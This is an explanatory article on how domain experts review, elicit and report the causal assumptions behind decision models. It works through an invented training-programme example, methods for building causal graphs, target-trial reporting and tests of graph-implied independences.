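# Human verification of assumptions in causal models used for decisions

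## What does a causal model assume, and why can data alone not confirm it?

A causal model describes which variables affect which, and people use it to predict the result of an action. A doctor who prescribes a drug uses such a model, usually an unwritten one, and so does an employment agency that decides whom to send on a training course. The model always contains assumptions that don't come from the data, such as that training affects employment and that no important influence is missing from the model.

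In human verification, people who know the subject examine these assumptions and judge whether they hold. This model review differs from a case review, in which a person checks one decision about one individual. All of a model's decisions follow from its assumptions, so an error that reviewers miss in them recurs in every case.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting the result of an action

An employment agency can use old records to predict which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months, as long as the patterns in those records continue to hold. The records alone cannot show whether a training course would help one of these people find work sooner, because they contain each person's outcome only under the decision the agency actually made. Someone who took the course and found a job might have found one without it.

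Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, base their argument about automated decisions on this gap. A decision is an intervention, so it helps bring about the outcome the model predicts. Developers therefore have to distinguish two similar-looking quantities: the causal estimand, which is the effect they want to know, and the statistical estimand, which they can compute from data, such as the difference between two observed averages. Only causal assumptions connect the two. If those assumptions are enough to express the effect in terms of observable quantities, the effect is identifiable, and the remaining problems are statistical ones, such as small samples and noisy measurement. Otherwise, the effect stays ambiguous however much data the developers collect.

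Many systems in use only compute a risk score, and somebody acts when the score passes a threshold. Kern and colleagues argue that these systems also rest on causal assumptions, but leave them unstated. For example, the developers of a hospital alarm for patients who are about to deteriorate want to know how a patient would fare without treatment, but their records come from wards where staff treated the patients who looked worst. Many of those patients recovered because of the treatment, so a model trained on the records will score similar patients as safe.

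Association may be enough for some decisions. Kern and colleagues give the example of hospital discharge, reasoning that keeping or releasing a patient typically does not change the course of the disease. But that is itself a causal claim, and it would be false on a ward where patients who go home early stop taking their medicine.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The arrows never form a loop, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A structural assumption is a claim about the presence, absence or direction of an arrow, or about a variable that the graph omits.

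Each variable in the graph also has a structural equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and everything else that affects it. Judea Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) uses the example y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of its symptom, β is the strength of the effect, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, but the arrow from disease to symptom means that the disease causes the symptom and not the reverse. In practice the exact form of the equation is often unknown, and the model includes only the assumption that y is some function of x and u.

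An intervention is a change to the equations. To represent the action of setting X to the value x, which Pearl writes do(X = x), one strikes out the equation that normally determines X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves every other equation alone. This gives two expressions that are easy to confuse:

- P(Y | X = x) is the share of people with outcome Y among those in whom one *sees* the value x.
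- P(Y | do(X = x)) is the share who would have outcome Y if someone *set* X to x for everybody.

The model also assumes that an intervention on one variable leaves the equations for the others unchanged. If an agency made its course compulsory and employers then stopped treating the certificate as evidence about applicants, the equation for finding a job would change along with the equation for taking the course.

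A missing arrow in a causal graph is a stronger assumption than an arrow. On Pearl's reading, an arrow only allows for an effect, which the data may later show to be large or negligible, while a missing arrow fixes the direct effect at exactly zero. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) therefore describes the substance of a diagram as "negative causal assertions". His example concerns farmers who fumigate the soil against eelworms to raise their oat yields. The diagram has no arrow from the eelworm population before fumigation to the yield, so anyone who accepts the diagram assumes that those early eelworms harm the oats only through the eelworms that are there later.

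Some writers read an arrow more strictly, as the assumption that a direct effect exists (*Description, prediction and causation*, 2020). The weaker reading, that a direct effect may exist, is more useful to a reviewer because it shows which mistakes are riskier. Omitting a necessary arrow can make the answer wrong, while adding an unnecessary one that points the right way leaves the model true, though it may then assume too little to yield an answer.

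### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Analysts often adjust for a third variable by comparing treated and untreated people within groups that share the same value of it, then averaging over the groups. The variables they adjust for form the adjustment set. Whether a variable belongs in the set depends on its place in the graph.

A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome. If the sicker patients get the drug, severity is a confounder, and an analysis that doesn't adjust for it will attribute effects of the illness to the drug. A mediator is a variable through which the action affects the outcome, as when a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide part of the drug's benefit, so an analysis of the total effect must not adjust for mediators.

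A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates an association where none existed. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, gives the example of two fair coins, which are independent until somebody reports that at least one shows tails. Then, if the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, but if the first shows tails, the second has a one-half chance of showing tails. Similarly, two unrelated diseases can become negatively correlated among hospital patients, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. A patient who lacks one disease must have had some other reason for admission.

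Pearl's 1995 paper condenses these rules into the back-door criterion. An adjustment set is sufficient if it contains nothing that the action affects, and if it blocks every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow *into* the action. Blocking a path means holding fixed some variable along it that is not a collider, or leaving a collider and all its effects alone. When a set Z passes, the effect follows from observed frequencies:

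P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), with the sum running over all values z.

### Eight hundred jobseekers

An invented example shows how much can depend on one arrow in a causal model. An employment agency has records on 800 jobseekers, 400 of whom it sent on a training programme. It also recorded who searched for work intensively.

| | Searched intensively | Did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the programme | 90 of 100 found work (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) |
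| Not on the programme | 240 of 300 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) |
| Difference | +10 points | +10 points | −5 points |

The programme looks beneficial among people who search hard for work and among those who do not, but harmful when the two groups are combined. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The results don't contradict each other, because most people on the programme belong to the group that finds less work with or without it. To decide whether to continue the programme, the agency must choose whether to rely on the separate results for each group or the combined result.

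Suppose first that search effort came before the programme, and that caseworkers mostly enrolled people who were not searching much. Search effort then has an arrow to the programme and another to finding work. It is a confounder, and the agency must adjust for it. Half of the 800 search intensively and half do not, so the formula gives

- with the programme for everybody: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%
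- with the programme for nobody: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

The effect is +10 points. Over 800 people that means 600 jobs instead of 520.

Now suppose that the agency assigned places without regard to search effort, and that the programme changed how hard people searched, for example because a full-day course left them few hours for applications. The arrow then runs from the programme to search effort, which is a mediator. No arrow points into the programme, so there is no back-door path to block. The plain comparison of 67.5% against 72.5% is the right one, and it gives an effect of −5 points, or 540 jobs instead of 580.

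The −5 is the sum of two effects. The course cut the share of intensive searchers from 75% to 25%, and intensive search is worth 30 points in either row of the table, so this effect is a loss of 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. With search effort held fixed, what people learned on the course adds 10 points. An agency that believed this version might end the programme, or it might move the classes to the evening to try to keep the 10-point gain without the 15-point loss.

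Both calculations assume no other confounding. Under that assumption, the same table supports opposite decisions, depending only on the direction of the arrow between search effort and the programme.

### Why more records of the same kind do not help

The confounder graph and the mediator graph fit the table identically. Take the 90 people who were on the programme, searched intensively and found work. In the confounder graph, search effort comes first. Half of all people search intensively, a quarter of those enrol, and 90% of these find work. In the mediator graph, the programme comes first. Half of all people enrol, a quarter of those search intensively, and 90% of these find work. Either way the product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.1125, which is 90 out of 800. Both graphs also reproduce every other cell exactly. With 800 million records the percentages would be more precise, but the two graphs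 would still fit them equally well.

Graphs that imply the same statistical independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a criterion for equivalence that people can check by eye. As *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) states it, two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure occurs where arrows from two variables meet at a third and no arrow joins the first two.

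In the jobseeker graphs, arrows join all three pairs of variables, so the graphs have the same skeleton and no v-structures. All six ways of putting the three variables in causal order pass the test, including one in which getting a job comes first and causes people to enrol. Everybody rejects that graph because they know people enrol before they get the job, but the correlations alone don't rule it out. Once getting a job is placed last, two graphs remain, and a dated record of when search effort changed would distinguish between them.

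Graphs with missing arrows are easier to test, since they imply independences that data may contradict. But several graphs are usually consistent with the same data. Without further assumptions, a program that searches the data for a graph can narrow the candidates only to a Markov equivalence class, which *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes as the set of all causal structures that could have generated the observed distribution.

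Even that much requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not cancel out by coincidence. In the mediator version of the example, they would have cancelled out if the course had stopped a third of participants, instead of half, from searching intensively. The loss and the gain would each have been 10 points, so the programme and employment would have looked unrelated even though the programme affected employment by two routes. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, notes that observed data cannot directly test faithfulness either.

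Even a skilled analyst can miss a wrong causal assumption. In *DoWhy*, a paper on a software library for causal analysis, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 data sets in which a treatment had a true effect of 10, all of it passing through a mediator, and then analysed them as if the mediator were a confounder. The estimates came out at zero with narrow confidence intervals, so nothing in the output looked wrong. A developer can test a predictive model by counting its errors on held-back data, but a causal estimate cannot be checked this way because the held-back data do not contain the effect either.

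*Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) shows why data alone cannot confirm a causal model, using four data sets that have the same statistical summaries and plots but different true effects. One contains a collider, one a confounder and one a mediator. The fourth contains a variable that induces bias but may look like a harmless background characteristic.

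These cases are constructed, but the problem is general. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* contains a theorem that observational data virtually always leave the results of interventions underdetermined; exceptions are possible but vanishingly rare among all possible models. The missing information therefore has to come from outside the observations, for example from an experiment. If the agency drew lots for places, search effort could no longer influence enrolment, and the plain difference between the groups would be near +10 under one graph and near −5 under the other. But Kern and colleagues point out that randomised data are rare where the stakes are high, because randomising there is often impractical or unethical. Without an experiment, people have to contribute knowledge of how the data arose.

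The order of events is the easiest such knowledge to obtain, but it does not always suffice. Suppose that the agency had recorded a score from an intake questionnaire instead of search effort, with exactly the same numbers. The score itself has no effect on anyone's job prospects. It reflects trust in the agency, which also makes people enrol, and good health, which also helps them find work. The agency recorded neither. The score is then a collider, a common effect of two hidden causes. It came before the programme, so it looks like a confounder, but adjusting for it would create a false association. The right answer is the unadjusted one, −5. Pearl shows that this structure, the confounder graph and the mediator graph can each produce any distribution that the others can. A reviewer therefore has to ask what a variable reflects as well as when it was recorded.

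### What a reviewer has to look for

Kern and colleagues recommend treating unverifiable causal assumptions as a "red flag" against deployment in decisions that affect safety, health or legal outcomes. For low-stakes tasks, they accept models without a causal foundation as heuristics. They also warn that causal claims can do harm when the assumptions are pure speculation, because drawing a graph can give people unwarranted confidence in them. Taken literally, the recommendation would rule out nearly every system that learns from observational records, since Pearl holds that every causal conclusion from such records rests on at least one assumption that can't be tested with them. Requiring someone to find and examine these assumptions before the system acts seems more workable. The assumptions fall under seven headings.

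1. Arrow direction. For each arrow, could the effect run the other way? In the example this question alone decides between +10 and −5.

2. Missing arrows. A graph with ten variables has 45 pairs, and every pair without an arrow is a claim of no direct effect. The mediator graph has no arrow from search effort to the programme, which amounts to saying that caseworkers ignored it when they assigned places. Somebody could ask them.

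3. Omitted common causes. Perhaps caseworkers picked people who seemed motivated in conversation, and motivation also gets people hired. Kern and colleagues observe that administrative data rarely allow anyone to recover the finer rules by which caseworkers decided. Bulbulia advises investigators to presume that unmeasured common causes exist and to plan a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how far an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes.

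4. Selection into the data. Suppose the file covers only people who were still registered after three months, and that participants stay registered until the course ends. Untrained people who found work quickly would be gone from the file while their trained counterparts remained, and the programme would look better than it was. Registration is a collider here, and the analyst has adjusted for it without doing anything. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* gives the parallel case of a study that includes only people with a college degree, when both childhood circumstances and school grades influence who gets one.

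5. Measurement. Does the recorded variable stand for the thing in the graph? If the agency asked about search effort at the end of the course, the answers describe effort after the programme, whatever the column heading suggests. "Sent on the programme" may also differ from "attended it", and the effect of an invitation is not the effect of the training.

6. Overlap between treated and untreated people, which statisticians call positivity. Each kind of person must have had some chance of either decision. In the table a quarter of the intensive searchers enrolled, so there are 100 people from whom to compute the 90%. Had the agency never enrolled anyone from that group, the cell would be empty, and any figure a model put there would be extrapolation. Gaps of this sort are at least visible in the data, and Bulbulia counts them as the only violation among the basic identification assumptions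 that data can reveal.

7. No interference between people. The calculation takes for granted that one person's chance of a job does not depend on who else took the course. In the example 560 people found work. If the district had exactly 560 vacancies, the trained may simply have taken jobs from the untrained, and sending all 800 on the programme would produce 560 jobs again, where the confounder graph predicts 600.

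## How are causal assumptions drawn from experts, written down and reported?

The people who could answer a reviewer's questions about a causal model rarely draw causal graphs. In the jobseeker example, caseworkers know how they assigned places, jobseekers know why they searched less during the course, and labour economists know what earlier studies found. An analyst has to collect this knowledge, use it to decide which arrows to draw and which to leave out, and keep a record that someone else can check. Much of the published guidance on this comes from health research.

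### Building a graph from published studies

In *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe a procedure for turning the results of a literature search into a graph. They illustrate it with a hypothetical study of whether parents' past drinking affects how much their adolescent children drink. The study controlled for the adolescent's sex and use of other substances.

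The procedure starts with mapping, in which the team draws the graph that the study's analysis implies, whether or not that graph is correct. An arrow runs from the parents' drinking to the adolescent's drinking. Controlling for a variable normally implies that it is a confounder, so the team draws arrows from each control variable to both kinds of drinking. The team then connects the control variables to each other, which makes the graph saturated, meaning that every pair of variables is connected. This graph has four variables, so it has six connections.

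Next comes translation, in which the team examines every connection in both directions.

1. Timing. Could the supposed cause have come before the effect? An adolescent's substance use cannot have caused the parents' earlier drinking.
2. Plausibility. Parents may have drunk before their child was born, but this did not determine the child's sex.
3. Theory. Does any formal theory support the connection? The team notes the answer but does not delete an arrow for lack of a theory, because an effect may exist that nobody has theorised about.
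4. A thought experiment. The team imagines that everybody in the study was male, then that everybody was female, and considers whether the average frequency of drinking would differ. If so, the arrow from sex to drinking stays.

In the example, reversing the arrow between substance use and the parents' drinking makes substance use a mediator, so the hypothetical researchers should not have controlled for it. They also controlled for sex, which is not a confounder because it affects the adolescent's drinking but not the parents'. Adjusting for sex could make the estimate more precise, but would not remove any bias.

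In the last stage, integration, the team combines the arrows it kept from all the studies in one graph. A study by Seljamo and colleagues adds two variables, family structure and the age at which adolescents began to drink. This creates new pairs of variables, which the team checks in the same way. The team may also merge variables that mean nearly the same thing, or that have the same causes and effects in the graph.

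Throughout, the team records its decisions and the reasons for them in a decision log, which it publishes with the graph. Ferguson and colleagues accept that the team's judgements are subjective, and rely on the log to open those judgements to criticism. The log also lists which arrows the team doubted and which could run either way, so that analysts can later recalculate the result with those arrows changed.

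The procedure depends heavily on what earlier researchers thought to measure. The combined graph for the two alcohol studies contains no confounder of the main effect. An inherited disposition to drink could be one, because it could make both parents and children drink more, but neither study controlled for it, so it will enter the graph only if someone on the team thinks of it. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, also warn that earlier researchers may have chosen their control variables without causal reasoning. They consider the procedure impractical for topics with a large literature, and it doesn't work well for topics with a very small one.

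### Building a graph in a workshop

When an intervention is new, the people who use it may know more about it than has been published. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes an online workshop about a service that lets patients in England exchange written messages with their general practice instead of phoning or visiting. The 20 participants were three patients, six health care staff, six researchers, three people who commission services for the National Health Service and two industry representatives. The workshop lasted two and a half hours, and participants worked in three groups, each with a facilitator.

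The plan had four phases. In the brainstorming phase, each group listed the outcomes it expected from online consultation and the factors that determine who uses it. In the refinement phase, each group focused on one outcome. The facilitators meant to start from a saturated graph and ask, for each variable, which arrows the group could omit and how confident people were that two variables were unrelated. The researchers had built graphs from the literature, which they would show participants in the exposition phase. In the reconciliation phase, they would combine all the graphs.

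The groups did not complete the plan. During refinement they mostly discussed which confounders to include, so the researchers had to fill in missing arrows afterwards. Exposition took place by e-mail. It isn't surprising that the groups didn't finish, because the final graph for one group's question, the effect on the use of hospital services, had 15 confounders. With the intervention and the outcome, that makes 17 variables and 136 pairs, which would have left about 13 seconds per pair in a half-hour session.

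Still, the experts at the workshop named the patient's level of English and digital literacy as confounders, which the research team had not found in the literature. These are fairly obvious influences on who writes to a doctor online. The experts and the team both named seven of the 15 confounders, including the patient's age, income and health condition. The team alone named the remaining six, such as the clinician's experience and the waiting time for other kinds of consultation.

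These numbers don't show that the final list is right. The researchers kept every confounder that either side proposed, which guards against omissions but not against variables that don't belong. For example, waiting time is a confounder if long waits before the practice introduced online consultation led patients to use it. But if online consultation then shortened waits, waiting time measured afterwards is a mediator. A record of the graph therefore needs to include when each variable was measured.

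### Building a graph for diagnosis and putting numbers on it

Emergency doctors often have to decide whether a feverish child has a urinary tract infection. Small children can't describe their symptoms, and skin bacteria easily contaminate urine samples. Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, built a causal graph of this problem at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, then based a diagnostic tool on it.

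A core team of four drafted a first graph from early data and their own knowledge. Nine more experts, from fields such as emergency medicine, microbiology and kidney disease, confirmed, corrected or extended it in workshops. The core team then wrote a description of every causal relationship and collected further comments through written feedback and individual meetings. They decided against a full Delphi procedure, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, because most of the relationships seemed uncontroversial.

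The finished graph has 29 variables. It separates the infection, which nobody observes directly, from the doctor's diagnosis of it. Bacteria on the skin can produce a positive laboratory culture either by travelling up the urinary tract and infecting it or by merely contaminating the sample. A simpler graph that defined infection as a positive culture would have hidden this difference, and with it the main source of wrong diagnoses.

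To calculate probabilities, the team converted the graph into a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The network has 36 variables, six of them unobservable. The conversion changed the model. For example, the team left out a rare route for infection, in which bacteria reach the urinary tract through the blood, and assumed that only one type of bacteria causes an infection at a time. The team published a full list of the differences. A reviewer who has approved the experts' graph still needs this list to check the model that makes the predictions.

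The experts agreed on the arrows much more than on some of the numbers. Eight of them estimated how readily different bacteria cause an infection, relative to a value of 1 for *E. coli*, the most common cause. Their estimates for Gram-positive bacteria ranged from 0.2 to 2.75. The mean was 0.98, almost the same as the value for *E. coli*, but only one expert gave an answer close to that. When Ramsay and colleagues varied the starting probabilities for the cause of infection by 20% in each direction, the predicted share of cases with a real infection ranged from 44% to 87%.

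The network's main estimate of this share was 68%, the same as the mean of the experts' guesses. Data can do little to correct such a guess when nobody can observe the infection. The network did predict laboratory results well. Given one child whose sample grew *E. coli* and one whose sample did not, it ranked them correctly about 86% of the time. But this tests its predictions of culture results, which do not always show correctly whether a child is infected.

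### What the guides leave out

Poppe and colleagues searched for guides to drawing causal graphs published up to March 2022 and found 11. None explained how to involve experts, and only the one by Ferguson and colleagues explained how to search the literature. Three described how to draw selection of people into the data, and one described how to draw measurement error. Rodrigues and colleagues published their workshop three months after the search ended, and Poppe and colleagues mention it as a possible way to consult experts.

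The guides also disagree about where to start. Six recommend adding arrows one at a time where there is reason to suspect an effect. Two recommend starting from a saturated graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables, and removing arrows. Both methods could lead to the same graph, but the reviewer learns more from the second. With the first, a missing arrow may mean that the experts rejected the effect or that nobody thought of it. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, likewise recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables and justifying those left out, because leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than including one. The drawback is the number of pairs to consider, as the workshop on online consultation found.

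A later guide, *How to use directed acyclic graphs* (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025), gives experts a larger role. A small team defines the question and drafts a graph that includes all known causes of the action, the outcome and selection into the study, measured or not. More experts then revise the graph until they agree. If they can't agree, the team keeps their versions as candidate graphs and repeats the analysis with each.

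Keeping the candidate graphs is better than forcing a consensus. If caseworkers disagreed about whether search effort influenced enrolment, a vote would produce one graph and one answer, either +10 or −5 points. The agency's managers would not learn that the decision depended on a question their staff disagreed about.

Feeney and colleagues also advise teams to register the graph publicly before the analysis, so that nobody can redraw it later to suit the available data or a preferred result.

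### Time tiers, forbidden arrows and grouped variables

Without drawing a whole graph, experts can provide useful assumptions by sorting the variables into time tiers, such as before enrolment, during the course and after it. Arrows may then run only within a tier or from an earlier tier to a later one. Two variables in different tiers therefore have one possible arrow between them instead of two, and the experts need to decide only whether it exists.

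Tiers may also make a graph easier to read. When Tennant and colleagues counted the variables and arrows in 144 published graphs, they made mistakes in 56 on the first attempt. The estimated error rate was 30% for graphs whose arrows all ran from left to right or top to bottom, and 41% for graphs with no consistent direction. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Since researchers who specialise in causal graphs miscounted more than a third of these graphs, a reviewer should ask for a written list of arrows as well as a picture.

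Experts can also say which arrows are impossible. In *Co-Developing Causal Graphs with Domain Experts Guided by Weighted FDR-Adjusted p-values*, Kling (2024) has them score each possible effect as 0 (impossible), 1 (could be), 2 (likely) or 3 (known). A score of 0 amounts to a forbidden arrow. The scores also record how certain the experts are, whereas an ordinary graph uses the same arrow for a well-established effect and a mere suspicion.

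Kling then shows the experts how well the graph fits the data, and the experts and modeller revise it together. This can reveal an oversight, but the experts' judgement is then no longer independent of the data to be analysed with the model. Kling demonstrates the method only on a toy example. A team that uses the method should record the scores before anyone sees the correlations.

Large graphs often contain grouped variables, which Tennant and colleagues call super-nodes. They found them in 17% of the graphs. Grouping saves space but can combine variables that need different treatment. If the employment agency's graph had a single variable called "motivation", covering search effort both before and during the course, it would be both a confounder and a mediator, and no rule could determine whether to adjust for it. Ferguson and colleagues allow variables to be merged when theory supports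 it, and treat identical incoming and outgoing arrows as a further sign that merging is safe. The two kinds of search effort have different arrows, because effort before the course affects enrolment, while effort during the course results from it.

### Writing down the question

Even a correct graph can lead to the wrong decision if it is used to answer a different question from the one the decision-maker asked. The question has to specify the people, the actions being compared, the outcome and when the outcome matters. Together these define the causal estimand.

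To see why this matters, suppose that the programme in the jobseeker example instead raised the employment rate by 20 points among people who searched intensively and did nothing for the others. Half of all jobseekers searched intensively, so the average effect over all jobseekers would be 10 points. Only a quarter of those enrolled did, so the average effect on them would be 5 points. An agency that wants to extend the programme to everybody needs the first number, and one that wants to know whether the existing programme is worth its cost needs the second.

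Researchers can make the question precise by describing the hypothetical experiment that would answer it, called the target trial. They first write its protocol, then explain how they will imitate each part with the records they have. For the employment agency, this might look as follows.

| Part of the protocol | Target trial | Available records |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Everyone who registers as unemployed | Only people still registered after three months |
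| Actions compared | A place on the course at the first interview, or no place for six months | Dates on which the agency offered places |
| Assignment | By lot | By the caseworkers' choice |
| Start of follow-up | The first interview | The first interview |
| Outcome | In work six months later | Employment register |
| Assumption needed | None beyond the lottery, if nobody drops out of sight | Search effort before the interview accounts for the caseworkers' choice |

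The first row of the table shows that people who found work quickly are missing from the records, and the last row shows what the agency has to assume because it did not draw lots.

Comparing the two columns also helps prevent mistakes about when to start follow-up. A patient who receives a drug three months after diagnosis must have survived those three months. If researchers count survival from diagnosis and compare this patient with people who never got the drug, they credit the drug with three months in which the patient could not have died. In a real trial, follow-up starts when patients are assigned to a treatment, so this mistake doesn't arise.

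*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* presents the TARGET statement, which lists 21 items that researchers should report when they use this method. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues drew 44 candidate items from a review of published studies, refined them through a survey of 18 experts and a three-day meeting, and tested the draft on 108 people. *JAMA* published the statement on 3 September 2025 (CAUSALab, *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*), and the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists a simultaneous version in the *BMJ*.

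The checklist places the target trial and its imitation side by side, much like the table above. For each effect, authors must describe the assumptions that connect it to the data and name the variables involved. The statement covers trials that assign individuals to treatments and studies that adjust for confounders measured at the start. Because it is a reporting standard, a study can satisfy it with an assumption that is clearly stated but false. Cashin and colleagues say that a target trial removes errors in how researchers use the data, while confounding, measurement error and missing data remain.

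### Graphs or potential outcomes?

The target trial comes from a tradition that can do without graphs. In the potential outcomes framework, each person has one outcome for every possible action: Y(1) if they take the course and Y(0) if they don't. Only one of the two ever happens. To estimate an effect from records, analysts usually assume that

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ T | X

where T is whether the person took the course, X is the adjustment set and ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, people with the same X who did and did not take the course would have fared equally well if all of them had taken it, and equally well if none had.

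Pearl argues that hardly anybody can judge such an independence statement directly, because it concerns outcomes that never happened. A caseworker would struggle to say whether potential employment is independent of enrolment given search effort, but can say what else influenced the choice of participants and whether it also helps people find work. A graph breaks the independence statement into claims like these, and the back-door criterion determines whether they together imply it.

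Many economists are unconvinced by causal graphs. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, discusses why much of the work in economics is closer to potential outcomes than to graphs. Critics of graphs object that nobody can justify a full graph of a realistic problem, with its hundred or more pairs of variables. Feeney and colleagues, who favour graphs, concede that with very many variables a plausible graph may be nearly impossible to draw. They suggest a shortcut in which experts need to know only whether each variable causes the action or the outcome. The shortcut works only if the list of candidate variables is sufficient to remove confounding, and they admit this is hard to justify without the full graph.

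Another objection is that graphs suit some research designs badly because their arrows don't express the assumption that matters. Suppose the agency invites people to the course by lottery. Of those invited, 60% attend, and 20% of those not invited attend anyway. Invitations raise the employment rate by 4 percentage points. If an invitation affects employment only through attendance, the usual calculation divides the 4 points by the 40-point difference in attendance, which gives an effect of 10 points for people who attend because of the invitation.

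The calculation also assumes that nobody attends only if *not* invited. Suppose that 10% of people do, 50% attend because of the invitation, 10% always attend and 30% never do. The attendance figures remain 60% and 20%. If the course improves the chances of employment by 6 points for those who attend because of the invitation, and worsens them by 10 points for those who attend only if not invited, invitations raise employment by 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 points, as before. The calculation still gives 10, but the correct answer is 6.

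An arrow from invitation to attendance allows the effect to differ in direction from person to person, so the graph is the same whether or not some people would attend only if they were not invited. The assumption that there are no such people therefore has to be written in words or in potential outcomes. This may be one reason why Tennant and colleagues found no articles that used graphs to analyse randomised trials or natural experiments.

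People can use both notations. Ferguson and colleagues use potential outcomes to decide whether to keep an arrow in a graph, and Rodrigues and colleagues use a graph to defend an assumption about potential outcomes. A graph, with a written list of any assumptions it can't show, is the better starting point for reviewers who know the subject but not the statistics.

### What researchers actually report

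Early reporting of causal graphs was poor. Tennant and colleagues examined 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 62% made a graph available, and 21% stated the estimand. Of the 144 articles with a graph, only eight cited evidence for any of the arrows, and none reported testing the graph against the data. The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so such a graph leaves 37 pairs without an arrow, each an assumption that neither variable directly affects the other.

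This audit describes only part of the practice up to 2017. Tennant and colleagues found the articles by searching titles, abstracts and keywords and looking for citations of DAGitty, a free program for drawing graphs, so they probably missed many others. They also did not judge whether the graphs were plausible.

Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Of these graphs, 15% came with citations to published evidence for the arrows. Another 15% came with a statement that evidence existed but no citation, and the rest came with neither. Expert involvement was reported for only 15%. Experts may have helped with the others too, since many medical researchers are experts in their subject and may not have thought it worth mentioning.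 But without a report, readers can't tell whether a specialist, a statistician or a language model supplied the assumptions.

In 39 of the 72 cases (54%), the researchers adjusted for a different set of variables than their graph implied. In 19 of the 67 graphs that identified confounders, they left some out of the analysis, usually because the data were missing. In 23 of the 72 cases, they adjusted for additional variables, most of which appeared in the graph but not as confounders.

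Adding a variable that affects only the outcome is usually harmless, whereas leaving out a confounder or adding a mediator can bias the estimate. Deng and Du did not examine how the mismatches affected the estimates, so the 54% does not measure how many results were wrong. They also included only studies whose researchers had used a graph to choose variables and made it available.

Tennant and colleagues recommend that authors publish two estimates, one with the adjustment set that the graph implies and one with the set they prefer, which would let readers judge the effect of a mismatch. In their sample, 101 of the 234 articles reported the estimate that followed from the graph.

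## Which assumptions can be tested against the data?

Once experts have drawn a causal graph, an analyst can check whether the data contradict the independences that its missing arrows imply. A violation counts against the graph, but a graph that passes may still be wrong, since other graphs can imply the same independences.

### Reading independences off a graph

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-separated variables must be independent. Whether a path is blocked depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along it. They can meet in three patterns, which the employment agency's records can illustrate if they also show how busy each office was.

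- Chain: caseload → programme → search effort. If busy offices enrol fewer people and the programme changes how hard people search, caseload and search effort are associated. Holding programme status fixed blocks the path, so among participants, caseload and search effort are independent.
- Fork: programme ← trust in the agency → questionnaire score. Programme and score are associated because they share a cause. Holding trust fixed removes the association.
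- Collider: caseload → programme ← search effort. Here caseload and search effort are independent to begin with, and holding programme status fixed makes them associated.

In general, once a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) calls this rule the causal Markov condition. As Textor (2015) explains in *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty*, the drawing program DAGitty can derive these independencies from the graph, so nobody has to work them out by hand.

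A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, which is why the analyst could not test the original jobseeker graphs. Each missing arrow implies at least one independence, which the analyst can test only if the agency recorded all the variables involved.

### Adding office caseload to the jobseeker example

Suppose half of the 800 jobseekers registered at quiet offices and half at busy ones. The quiet offices enrolled 65% of their jobseekers and the busy ones 35%. If caseload directly affects only who is sent on the programme, the two graphs predict different shares of intensive searchers.

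| Share who searched intensively | Confounder graph: quiet offices | Confounder graph: busy offices | Mediator graph: quiet offices | Mediator graph: busy offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobseekers | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| On the programme | 31% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| Not on the programme | 86% | 69% | 75% | 75% |

Both halves of the table match the original records when the two kinds of office are combined. But if search effort came before the programme, caseload and search effort must be unrelated in the whole group and related only within each programme group. If the programme changed search effort, the two are related in the whole group but not within each programme group.

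The agency can therefore compare all jobseekers at quiet offices with all those at busy ones. A 15-point gap between two groups of 400 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The added variable lets the agency test a dispute that 800 million records without it could not settle.

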